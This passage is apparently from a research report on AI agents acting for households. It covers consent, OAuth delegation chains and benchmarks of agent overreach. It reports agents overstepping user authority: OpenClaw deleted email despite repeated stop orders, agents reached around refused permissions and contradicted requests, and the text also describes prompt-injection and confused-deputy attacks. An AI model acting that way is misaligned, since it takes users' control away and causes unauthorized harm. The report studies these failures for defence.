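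The agents also acted against each other's users. In 65% to 77% of the runs, at least one agent made a change that contradicted the request, such as adding an item the person had declined. In more than half of the runs with the two Claude models, agents made unsupported claims about a person. Such a claim could be that someone had agreed to something. However, one of those two models, Claude Opus 5, also judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

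Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed scenarios with a simple check that stopped an agent from placing the order while it had unread messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns kept the request, compared with 46% of unchanged reruns. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only one lead agent place the order did no better than an unchanged rerun, although a safety lead had helped the programming teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

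Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook the patients those appointments displaced. Stricter instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 71% to 95%. The coordinator, which didn't have the stricter instructions, succeeded 84% of the time.

In scenarios where researchers shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the budget went to more valuable work. A good result for the group can therefore hide an action that one member would have refused. The experiments measured group results and simulated every user, so they don't show which arrangement real families would prefer.

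The coordinator does better partly because it receives all the information in one place, but this also reduces residents' privacy. To have an early dinner, a resident would have to tell the household's agent about their medication, and whoever administers that agent might be able to read the conversation. In terms of contextual integrity, information meant for a doctor or a partner would reach a new recipient.

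### Should the whole household have to agree?

One response is *household-level consent*, under which a device or a connection between devices works only if everyone who lives there agrees. The main argument for it is that many inferences are about the whole household. For example, sharing "the house is empty" reveals that every resident is out. With a joint decision, a partner or an older child would also have a say before the person with the password had set everything up, and they would learn what the devices do. Apthorpe and colleagues found that people put great weight on the owner's consent, and the consent of a partner whose movements are picked up by the same sensor seems to deserve much the same weight.

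However, requiring unanimity would block many connections. Suppose each of three residents is 60% likely to accept a connection, independently of the others. All three would accept it only 22% of the time, a majority 65% of the time, and at least one 94% of the time. Requiring only one resident's acceptance is close to what happens now, when any enthusiastic member can install a device. Hsu and colleagues assumed this standard when they estimated that most households would accept the risky rules in the study. Family members influence each other, so real figures would differ, but the choice of voting rule could matter as much as anyone's opinion of the device.

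A veto can also do harm, because one resident may need a fall detector that another finds intrusive. If a household votes on every connection, its members will soon vote without reading the requests.

The more serious objection is that the people who most need protection may be the least able to refuse. If a controlling partner demands agreement, the system will record that both people consented, and the partner can later point to that record. The partner would also notice a refusal, because the device would stop working. A live-in nanny has the same difficulty refusing her employer. Young children can't give informed agreement, and a household vote can't bind a guest or a friend who sends an email.

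It probably makes sense to require joint agreement only for sensors in shared rooms that identify or record people, and for any inference about the household that leaves the home. People are fairly relaxed about devices in the same house sharing data, so making residents agree before an "away" status can lower the heating would gain little. Each resident should decide separately about their own mailbox, calendar and phone location, and be able to withdraw consent without another resident's approval. For people who can't freely agree, the maker would have to limit what the device does, regardless of what the account holder chooses. For example, a hub that deleted its presence history every night could still turn down the heating, but a former partner with the password could not look up when someone was out last week.

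## Can a chain of software agents prove who authorized an action?

The courier's agent in the "away" chain receives only an instruction to cancel a delivery, whatever the members of the household have agreed. Before acting, it needs evidence that the instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. Online services usually rely on an *access token*, a piece of data that one program presents to another to show what it is allowed to do. Today's tokens can show whose account a request concerns and which program is making it, but they show much less about how the permission passed through the programs in between.

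### How an access token works

Someone who wants a calendar app to show their flights could give it their airline password. But the app could then also cancel the flights, and the user could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets the user grant a limited permission instead. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use a similar example to explain the roles. The calendar app is the *client*, and the airline system that holds the itinerary is the *resource server*. A third system, the *authorization server*, deals with the user and issues tokens:

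1. The app sends the user to the authorization server and asks for permission to read itineraries.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request, so the app never learns the password.
3. The authorization server gives the app a token.
4. The app presents the token to the airline, which checks it and returns the itinerary.

A common kind of token is a short text with named fields. The field "sub" (subject) identifies the user, "aud" (audience) identifies the service that should accept the token, "scope" lists the permitted actions, and "exp" gives the expiry time. The authorization server digitally signs the token with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a change to any field.

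A signed token can still be stolen. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them, so authorization servers often make them expire within minutes. South and colleagues explain that OAuth also had to let access continue while the user is offline. That suits an assistant that works overnight, but it means a valid token is not evidence that the user knows about a particular request.

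### The confused deputy

A program may hold authority from several parties at once and use the wrong party's. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file where the compiler, a program that translates code, would write its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Tymshare's permission covered that file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

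Each part of the system followed its rules. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to the directory, and the compiler wrote where the customer told it to. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone gets it to use a power that it has and they lack.

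Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a thing and grant the power to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file instead of typing a name, and nobody could pass on a capability for the billing file without having one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

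An AI assistant can easily become a confused deputy because it often reads text from people who have no authority over it. Muse, for example, could send messages for Matt Robb, and strangers wrote to it. After he told it to stop giving out his address, his friends could still get the address by asking, although they could not send anything from his account themselves.

### Three handovers under token exchange

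Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and notify the participants. The assistant passes the job to a calendar agent, which moves the meeting and calls an email service to send the notices. The request has been handed over three times.

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way to issue a new token for each handover. Before calling the email service, the calendar agent sends the authorization server the token it received from the assistant. The agent can add a second token to prove its own identity, and can specify the service and scope it wants. The server issues a new token for the email service if its policy allows the request.

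The "act" (actor) field identifies the program acting for the user. If the server records every step, the tokens contain the following:

| Handover | "sub" | "act" | "scope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | User | None, although another field can identify the assistant as the client | Change calendar, send email |
| Assistant to calendar agent | User | Assistant | Change calendar, send email |
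| Calendar agent to email service | User | Calendar agent, with the assistant nested inside | Send email |

Without its expiry time and signature, the last token looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "aud": "email-service",
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "email:send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "calendar-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The email service can check that an authorization server it trusts signed the token, that the token is meant for it and has not expired, and that the scope includes sending email. It can also check that the calendar agent is the current actor. But the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only" and forbids services to use them in access decisions. Even if the email service is not set to trust the assistant, it must not refuse to send the notices because the assistant is named in the nested field.

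The authorization server may also omit every actor from the token, which Jones and colleagues call *impersonation*, as opposed to delegation. The email service then receives a token that identifies only the user, so it cannot detect that an agent is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 report for the OpenID Foundation (which maintains a login standard built on OAuth), found that agents' actions often cannot be distinguished from their users' actions.

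Token exchange doesn't guarantee narrower permissions, either. The calendar agent can ask for a narrower scope, but the standard leaves the decision to the server's policy. The standard also doesn't make the new token's validity depend on the old one's, so if the user withdraws the assistant's permission a minute later, the email service may still accept the token it has received.

### Recording each delegation

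If someone later disputes the email, the "act" field provides little evidence. It names the programs but not the limits that each placed on the next. Only the authorization server writes the field, so nothing in it proves that the assistant agreed to pass its authority to the calendar agent.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a second field to fill these gaps. They wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The field, "delegation_chain," holds one record for each time an agent delegates to another. A record must identify both agents, give the time and carry the authorization server's signature. It can also include:

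- the scope or a more detailed policy
- a plain-language summary of the task
- a reference to the user's original consent
- a signature from the delegating agent, which the draft recommends but doesn't require

In the meeting example, a record could show that the assistant let the calendar agent send notices about one meeting. If the record required both signatures, the authorization server could not invent it alone, and the assistant's operator could not easily deny it. If the calendar agent delegated to another agent, the server would add a second record. The email service would check that the agent that received authority in the first record was the one that delegated it in the second, and that the second record did not grant a broader scope than the first.

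Liu and colleagues describe the second signature as evidence of the delegator's consent, but here the delegator is software. The signature shows that someone used the assistant's key, but not that the user wanted the calendar agent involved. The draft relies on a separate step for the user's approval, in which the authorization server can pause the request and send the user to a page that describes the proposed delegation. It should do so when the agent is new to the user, when the action is risky or when the request crosses into another organization's systems. The server can skip the page if the user has already set a *standing rule*, a permission decision made in advance for a class of actions.

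Checking that each policy is narrower than the last can also be difficult. A program can easily compare two lists of permitted actions, but some policies are themselves small programs, and according to the draft, comparing those may be too hard. A service may then rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the server made the comparison, which again places much of the trust in the server.

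Longer chains also make larger tokens. Each record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five records could take up more than half of the 8 kilobytes that many web systems allow for request headers. The draft recommends a default limit of five delegations and suggests that tokens could contain only a link to the full chain.

This is an individual proposal that expires on December 8, 2026 unless renewed, and it has several rivals. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six versions that differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Another IETF draft lets the client sign a further token for its delegate, so the authorization server issues only the original. A third, the IETF's *OAuth Authz Request Delegation Chain* (2026), has the server check the whole path before it issues any token. *OAuth Actor Profile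 for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says such work is needed because existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors.

### How authority shrinks along a chain

*Attenuation* is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes along a chain. The usual way to enforce it is to give each agent only the overlap between the authority it receives and what its role allows. If *S*₀ is the set of actions the user permits and *R*ᵢ is the set that the role of agent *i* allows, then agent *i* receives

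*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ

An action missing from any earlier set can't return later, because an overlap never contains anything that was missing from either set.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies this rule to the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take and the kinds of data it may handle. Prohibited combinations instead accumulate along the chain, so a ban that applies to one agent also applies to every later agent. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session.

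Muruaga also gives each session a budget with six ceilings, which limit the number of delegations, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computation. None of them limits how much money agents spend, but a spending limit could work like the ceiling on total damage. Each agent's limits can't exceed those of the agent before it, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against those limits.

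Suppose the user is organizing a workshop and allows the assistant to spend $100. The assistant pays $30 for a room. It then passes the job to the calendar agent, which reserves a projector for $20 and asks the email service to notify the guests. The email service charges for text-message reminders.

| | Assistant | Calendar agent | Email service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role allows | Read email, send email, read calendar, change calendar, pay | Send email, read calendar, change calendar, delete calendar, pay | Read email, send email, pay |
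| Authority received | Read email, send email, read calendar, change calendar, pay | Send email, read calendar, change calendar, pay | Send email, pay |
| Spending ceiling | $100 | $80 | $60 |
| Already spent in the chain | $0 | $30 | $50 |
| Can still spend | $100 | $50 | $10 |

The calendar agent's role allows it to delete the calendar, but the user never granted that permission, so the agent doesn't receive it. The user did grant permission to read email, and the email service's role allows reading email. But the calendar agent's role doesn't, so that permission is lost at the second handover and can't be regained at the third.

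If the user also limits the chain to three handovers, the email service has to do the job itself. It cannot bring in a translation agent, even one that spends nothing and has a very narrow scope.

Spending limits are harder to enforce than lists of actions because they depend on what has already been spent. Suppose the assistant has spent $30 and starts two calendar agents at the same time. If each agent's token records an $80 limit and $30 spent, each could spend another $50, bringing the total to $130 without either agent exceeding its own limit. The system therefore needs a running total outside the tokens. Muruaga's design tracks the budget in infrastructure that the agents can't change and updates it before each action.

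Muruaga proves that the potential damage can't increase at any handover, provided the infrastructure is secure and counts earlier use. If an attacker takes over the calendar agent, for example, the harm stays within that agent's scope and remaining budget.

Muruaga tested the rules on attacks from public benchmarks. Each test inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the model had already obeyed, so the results didn't depend on how well a model resisted. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents, the rules reduced the success rate of attempts to steal data from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. Checking actions against a purpose declared at the start reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The rules also blocked some legitimate work, lowering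 task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

The overlap rule can only be as precise as the roles and permissions it combines. If the resident in the "away" chain has granted "manage parcels" and the assistant's role includes cancelling deliveries, the overlap includes cancellation, even though the resident may have meant to allow only tracking.

### Crossing from one company to another

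In the meeting example, one authorization server dealt with every agent, which is realistic inside a company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when a user's agent calls several tools under one organization's control and the user is present, but less well when agents work on their own for long periods or cross organizational boundaries. The resident's assistant and the courier's agent interact across such a boundary, so the courier has no automatic reason to trust a token from the assistant's maker.

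A nearly finished standard describes how a program can use a token from one organization's authorization server to obtain one from another's. In August 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues was awaiting final editing before publication. The method carries the user's identity from one organization to the other, but according to Liu and colleagues, the draft doesn't specify how the second server should represent the information it receives.

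South compares two ways to narrow permissions as they pass from agent to agent. With token exchange, each agent must contact an authorization server to get a narrower token. This takes time, but it gives the server control over policy and makes withdrawing permission easier. Other formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow its own token without contacting anyone. In a Macaroon, the agent adds a restriction and calculates a new signature from the old signature and the new text. The next agent receives only the new signature and can't recover the old one from it, so it can't remove the restriction.

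South calls withdrawing authority from such a chain "largely unsolved," because the user may cancel the assistant's access after it has passed narrower tokens to other agents. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, but with the 5 to 15 minutes that Liu and colleagues recommend, an agent could keep acting for up to 15 minutes after the user withdrew permission, which is long enough to send the emails. South therefore suggests also limiting how many operations a token permits.

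Some agents bypass all of these records. A browser agent that logs in as the user and clicks buttons on a courier's website may never present a delegation token, and its clicks may look like the user's to the website.

### Signatures from the user

Most of the mechanisms above depend on the authorization server to state what the user allowed. South and colleagues propose that the user also sign the delegation. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The third, the *delegation token*, links the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. The user signs the delegation token, so a service could check the user's signature as well as the server's.

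The user still has to express the limits in a form that software can enforce. South and colleagues argue that plain language alone isn't reliable enough, since people and models may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data." They suggest having a language model translate the user's instructions into precise rules, which the user then reviews. For instance, permission to use the folders for one project, except those about money, would become a list of allowed and forbidden folders. They left testing the accuracy of such translations to later work. They also favor limiting which resources an agent can use over limiting its tasks, because a system can list folders more easily than everything an agent might do with them.

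Payment protocols apply the same idea to purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, calls its signed records *mandates*. A user who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate can show the card network or bank that an agent took part.

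A cart mandate is stronger evidence of what the user wanted than an intent mandate, because the user approves a specific purchase. With an intent mandate, the agent decides whether an offer fits the user's conditions. A user who signs for "a keyboard under $100" might want one for a computer, but the agent could buy a small electric piano for $90. That purchase meets the signed conditions, and the seller can produce the user's genuine signature.

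### What MCP and A2A require

MCP, which connects agents to tools, originally had no rules for authentication. Its July 2026 revision uses OAuth, but support for authorization is still optional, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells authorization software.

For developers who support authorization, Model Context Protocol (2026) sets two rules that reduce the risk of a confused deputy. A client must specify the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for other servers. Without that check, a malicious app with a token for a user's shopping list might be able to use it to access their calendar. The specification also forbids a server from accepting such a token and passing it to another service. These rules secure each connection separately, but they don't give the last service a history of the chain.

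An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says an MCP client that needs more permission should request the new scopes while keeping those it requested before. This avoids interrupting work that depends on the earlier permission, but an agent that runs for a week could accumulate a lot of access. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what the agent can pass on.

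The specification for A2A, a protocol that connects agents to each other, requires servers to authenticate every request. Clients get the credentials outside the protocol. Google Cloud's implementation, for example, requires a Google OAuth scope.

Version 1.0 of A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization, and the request can travel back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system to fill that gap. Without such an addition, two companies could both follow A2A and still disagree about whether "yes, cancel it" applied to one delivery or all of them.

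The mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens | In wide use |
| Token exchange with the "act" field | Published standard; recording the actors is optional |
| MCP and A2A authorization rules | In the current specifications; optional in MCP |
| Passing identity between companies' authorization servers | Near publication in August 2026 |
| AP2 payment mandates | Published specification |
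| Signed records of each delegation | Competing drafts |
| Delegation tokens signed by the user | Research proposal by South and colleagues |
| Overlapping scopes with session budgets | Research software by Muruaga |

### What a valid signature cannot show

Suppose the "away" chain used all of these mechanisms while the resident was asleep upstairs. The assistant presents a token with the resident as the subject and itself as the actor. The token's scope includes changing deliveries, the record has every signature, and the chain is within its limits. The courier's agent cancels the parcel because all its checks succeed, and none of them covers whether anyone is home.

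The draft by Liu and colleagues includes a field for a summary of the task, so the assistant could write "Customer away, cancel today's delivery." Its signature would prove that nobody had altered the summary since the assistant signed it, but the summary would still be false if the resident were at home. The hub could also sign its sensor readings, which would show the courier what "away" was based on. But if the resident's phone were in a friend's car, the signed reading would give the phone's position accurately but not the resident's.

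The facts can also change after the server issues the token, but the token's contents stay fixed, as *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out. The paper proposes attaching conditions to a delegation and checking them at each request. That would help if the resident came home ten minutes after the assistant received its token, provided the hub had noticed.

The records are equally limited as evidence of what the user meant. An agent can go beyond what its user asked while all its credentials remain valid, because a credential may leave out the purposes and conditions behind a permission, as Bucci and Lu observe. In Robb's case, a complete set of signed records would probably have confirmed Meta's finding about the "Allow Always" setting without showing what he thought he was agreeing to.

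## How often do AI assistants go beyond what they were asked to do?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw while it was sorting her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can manage an inbox, calendar and other accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

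The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshots of the conversation, in which she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and told the agent to stop twice more by 6:03. It kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 were lost.

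Yue had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent's software condenses the earlier part, a process called *compaction*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the condensed version left out the order to wait. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake."

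Authority is the only one of the three questions about a chain that matters here. Yue had let the agent read the inbox, and its actions didn't depend on a false belief about where she was or what she was doing. But she hadn't authorized it to delete anything.

### A test built from real cases

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how often AI agents overreach. Its test, AuthorizationBench, is based on 44 documented cases of overreach from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. Each case lists the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the instruction. In one case, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. Reporting the correct fix completes the task, but posting on the forum from the user's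 account is overreach.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into tasks and made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the temptation to overstep, for a total of 286 tasks. Agents worked on them in simulated apps. They could always finish the task without overstepping, but nothing stopped them from doing so. A simulated user answered the agents' questions, approving anything within the task and refusing anything outside it, but never volunteered a warning.

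Zhang and colleagues tested four models in three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. They ran each model at a low and a high setting for how much it reasons before acting. Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results and agreed with a human annotator about overreach in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

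Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, and the highest was 26.6%.

| Model | Completed the task | Overreached | Asked the user something before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 30% |

Agents overreached about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (19.7%). In one failed run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before finishing. A company that tests an agent only by counting finished tasks can't tell how often it overreaches.

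More reasoning made no overall difference either, with 19.3% overreach at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. But individual models differed. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Longer reasoning may make a model less likely to miss a limit, or it may turn up more things for the model to do.

Agents were also about as likely to overreach when it would cause direct harm, such as a lost file or a leaked record, as when it wouldn't. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in this respect, the rates were 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. More than a third of all the overreach occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm, so a safety test that checks only for direct harm would miss it.

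### Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions

Much research on agent security concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Zhang and colleagues compared these attacks with ordinary pressures in 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks. Agents overreached in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions.

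The ordinary pressures to go beyond a request are familiar from office life. The user's request may be vague about where to stop, or an old instruction may still seem to apply. The agent may find something urgent next to the files it is supposed to handle, or the permitted method may take more steps than a shortcut. There may also be so much material that the agent loses track of a limit mentioned early on, which is roughly what happened to Yue.

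The difference may arise because developers train models to distrust commands from strangers, and a messy folder doesn't look like a command. But the result doesn't show that attackers are the smaller danger, because the test used fixed malicious texts. A real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works and can choose the action that does the most damage.

### Did asking the user help?

In 31.8% of runs, agents asked the user at least one question before finishing. They overreached in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Overreach was less common in the runs with questions for every model and every harness.

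The link between asking the user questions and staying within limits is only an association. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning setting and the general subject of the task, but not for the individual task. Some tasks may both prompt a question and make the limits easy to see. For example, an agent buying a theater ticket may ask which seat the user wants, and that question would count even though it has nothing to do with authority. The simulated user was also unrealistic in that it was always available, never got tired of questions and always knew the limits. The researchers say studies with real people are needed before asking can be treated as the cause.

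The timing of the questions also weakens a causal reading. The agent asked at least one question in 313 of the runs with overreach. In 214 of these (68.4%), every question came after the agent had first overstepped, too late to prevent it. In the other 99, the agent asked at least one question beforehand and overstepped anyway. It may have asked about something else, or gone ahead after a refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several permission requests and then seeing the agent continue by another method.

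### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. That would be true only if everyday tasks resembled those in the test. The researchers built the test tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, which probably inflates the rate. In addition, 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious instructions, surely a much higher share than most people encounter in a normal week.

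If 2% of a person's everyday tasks contain a comparable temptation, and the agent overreaches in 19.2% of those and never in the others, it overreaches in about one task in 260 (0.02 × 0.192). If 20% of tasks contain one, the rate is about one in 26. Nobody seems to know what percentage of everyday tasks do. Even at the lower rate, someone who delegates 20 tasks a day would experience overreach about every two weeks.

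Other features of the test could make its rate too low. The judge looked only for the actions listed in advance for each task, so overstepping of any other kind wasn't counted. Runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns, too short to show problems that develop over days.

A given agent also tends to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and not on others. The researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. If agents overreached at random in 19% of runs, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one overreach (1 − 0.81³), but only 24.3% did. This helps developers a little, because they can study such a task once they find it. But a user who has seen an agent handle ten deliveries correctly still has little evidence of how it will handle its first refund.

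### When people disagree about what counts

All these rates depend on what the researchers counted as overreach. In one task, a musician asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human annotator counted this as overreach, but the judging model didn't. For such cases, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) excuses assumptions about details no reasonable user would care about, and it excuses going beyond the request if the user approved it during the session. It also considers whether and when the agent told the user what it had done.

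*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares models' judgments with people's on whether an assistant's action would go beyond what the user asked for. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can take the action, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students answered the same questions, and their majority answer served as the reference.

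Of these scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in only one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 p.m. The user asked for that change in the first version, but only asked the agent to find and report conflicts in the second. Other pairs vary how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result.

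Whether the user had requested the action mattered most by far. The ten models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the request no longer covered the action. Making the action irreversible lowered their rates by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered them by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result hardly mattered. The figures for reversibility and stakes are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs behind them turned out to change something else too.

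The students were more relaxed about unrequested actions. A majority of them would still have acted in 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user had asked for something narrower. They also often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three technically trained students are a small and unusual group, and Pochampally treats their answers as a reference point, not as the truth.

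High agreement with the students didn't mean much anyway. Pochampally wrote a three-line program that looked for risky words and phrases about missing information, and it agreed with them on 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. It had no idea what the user had asked for. (Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, to make this point.)

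### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. They no longer saw a proposed action and had to choose their own. They could still stop and ask at any time, but all ten did so less often than when they had judged the proposed action:

| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|
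| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

When judging, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did and asked most often, but it almost never asked when it had to do the work itself. Anyone choosing an assistant by its answers to questions like "Should you check with the user first?" could pick the wrong one.

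The cause of the drop is unclear because several things changed at once. The first set of instructions told the model to consider permission, and the second didn't mention it. A model that chooses its own action may also pick a safer one that needs no permission, although the models used the originally proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs. Still, the drop may help explain why models that almost always decline an unrequested action when someone shows it to them take such actions in a fifth of AuthorizationBench runs.

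### Explicit rules

Models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave three of them policies that settled whether to act or ask, and they chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time. Their few mistakes were all unnecessary questions. They made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from a test of retail customer service.

Coding agents show a similar effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless programming tasks. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the instructions didn't state what it was authorized to do, and in 0.0% when they did. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to a familiar kind of sentence rather than working out the limits from the task. That may be right, but the sentence also gave the agent information about those limits, which it would otherwise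 have to guess, sometimes wrongly.

This makes a written limit look like an easy and effective protection. It would probably have helped in the "away" chain, where "track my parcels, but never change or cancel a delivery" leaves less to guess than "track my parcels." But users can't list everything they don't want, and many of the cases behind AuthorizationBench involved actions the user hadn't thought to forbid. The rule also has to stay in the model's context. Yue's instruction was as explicit as any in these tests, and it worked until the software dropped it.

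### What users and news reports describe

Two studies from late 2026 sorted real complaints and incidents into types. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent handling a delegated task in a way they didn't expect. These contained 6,623 separate complaints, which the researchers divided into 23 categories. Four of them bear directly on authority:

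| Complaint | Number | Share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have just acted | 81 | 1.2% |
| It passed work to other agents, or gave them powers, beyond what the user had authorized | 42 | 0.6% |

There were more complaints about agents that ignored an explicit instruction (863) and about agents that kept running without getting anywhere (1,017).

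The posts can't show that agents fail to ask three times as often as they ask too much. People write about what surprised or annoyed them, and a deleted folder makes a better story than a needless question. They rarely post about an agent doing what it was asked to do. Most of the posts also came from communities interested in programming or in running models at home, and the language model that sorted them missed about a third of the complaints that human readers found.

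Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents to check whether the number of complaints reflected people's experience. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The ranking of failures by experience had essentially no relation to their ranking by complaints on Reddit. No participant mentioned excessive flattery when recalling a failure unprompted, but 13 of the 16 who read a description of it said they had experienced it.

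Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. These included taking consequential steps without asking and giving other agents too much power. If the participants are right, self-reports will undercount these failures, because users see every needless question an agent asks but may see no sign that it read an extra folder.

Reports like these are still useful for learning what can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues needed real cases to build their test, and developers who had never thought about unauthorized delegation can now read 42 complaints about it. But the reports don't give a rate, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

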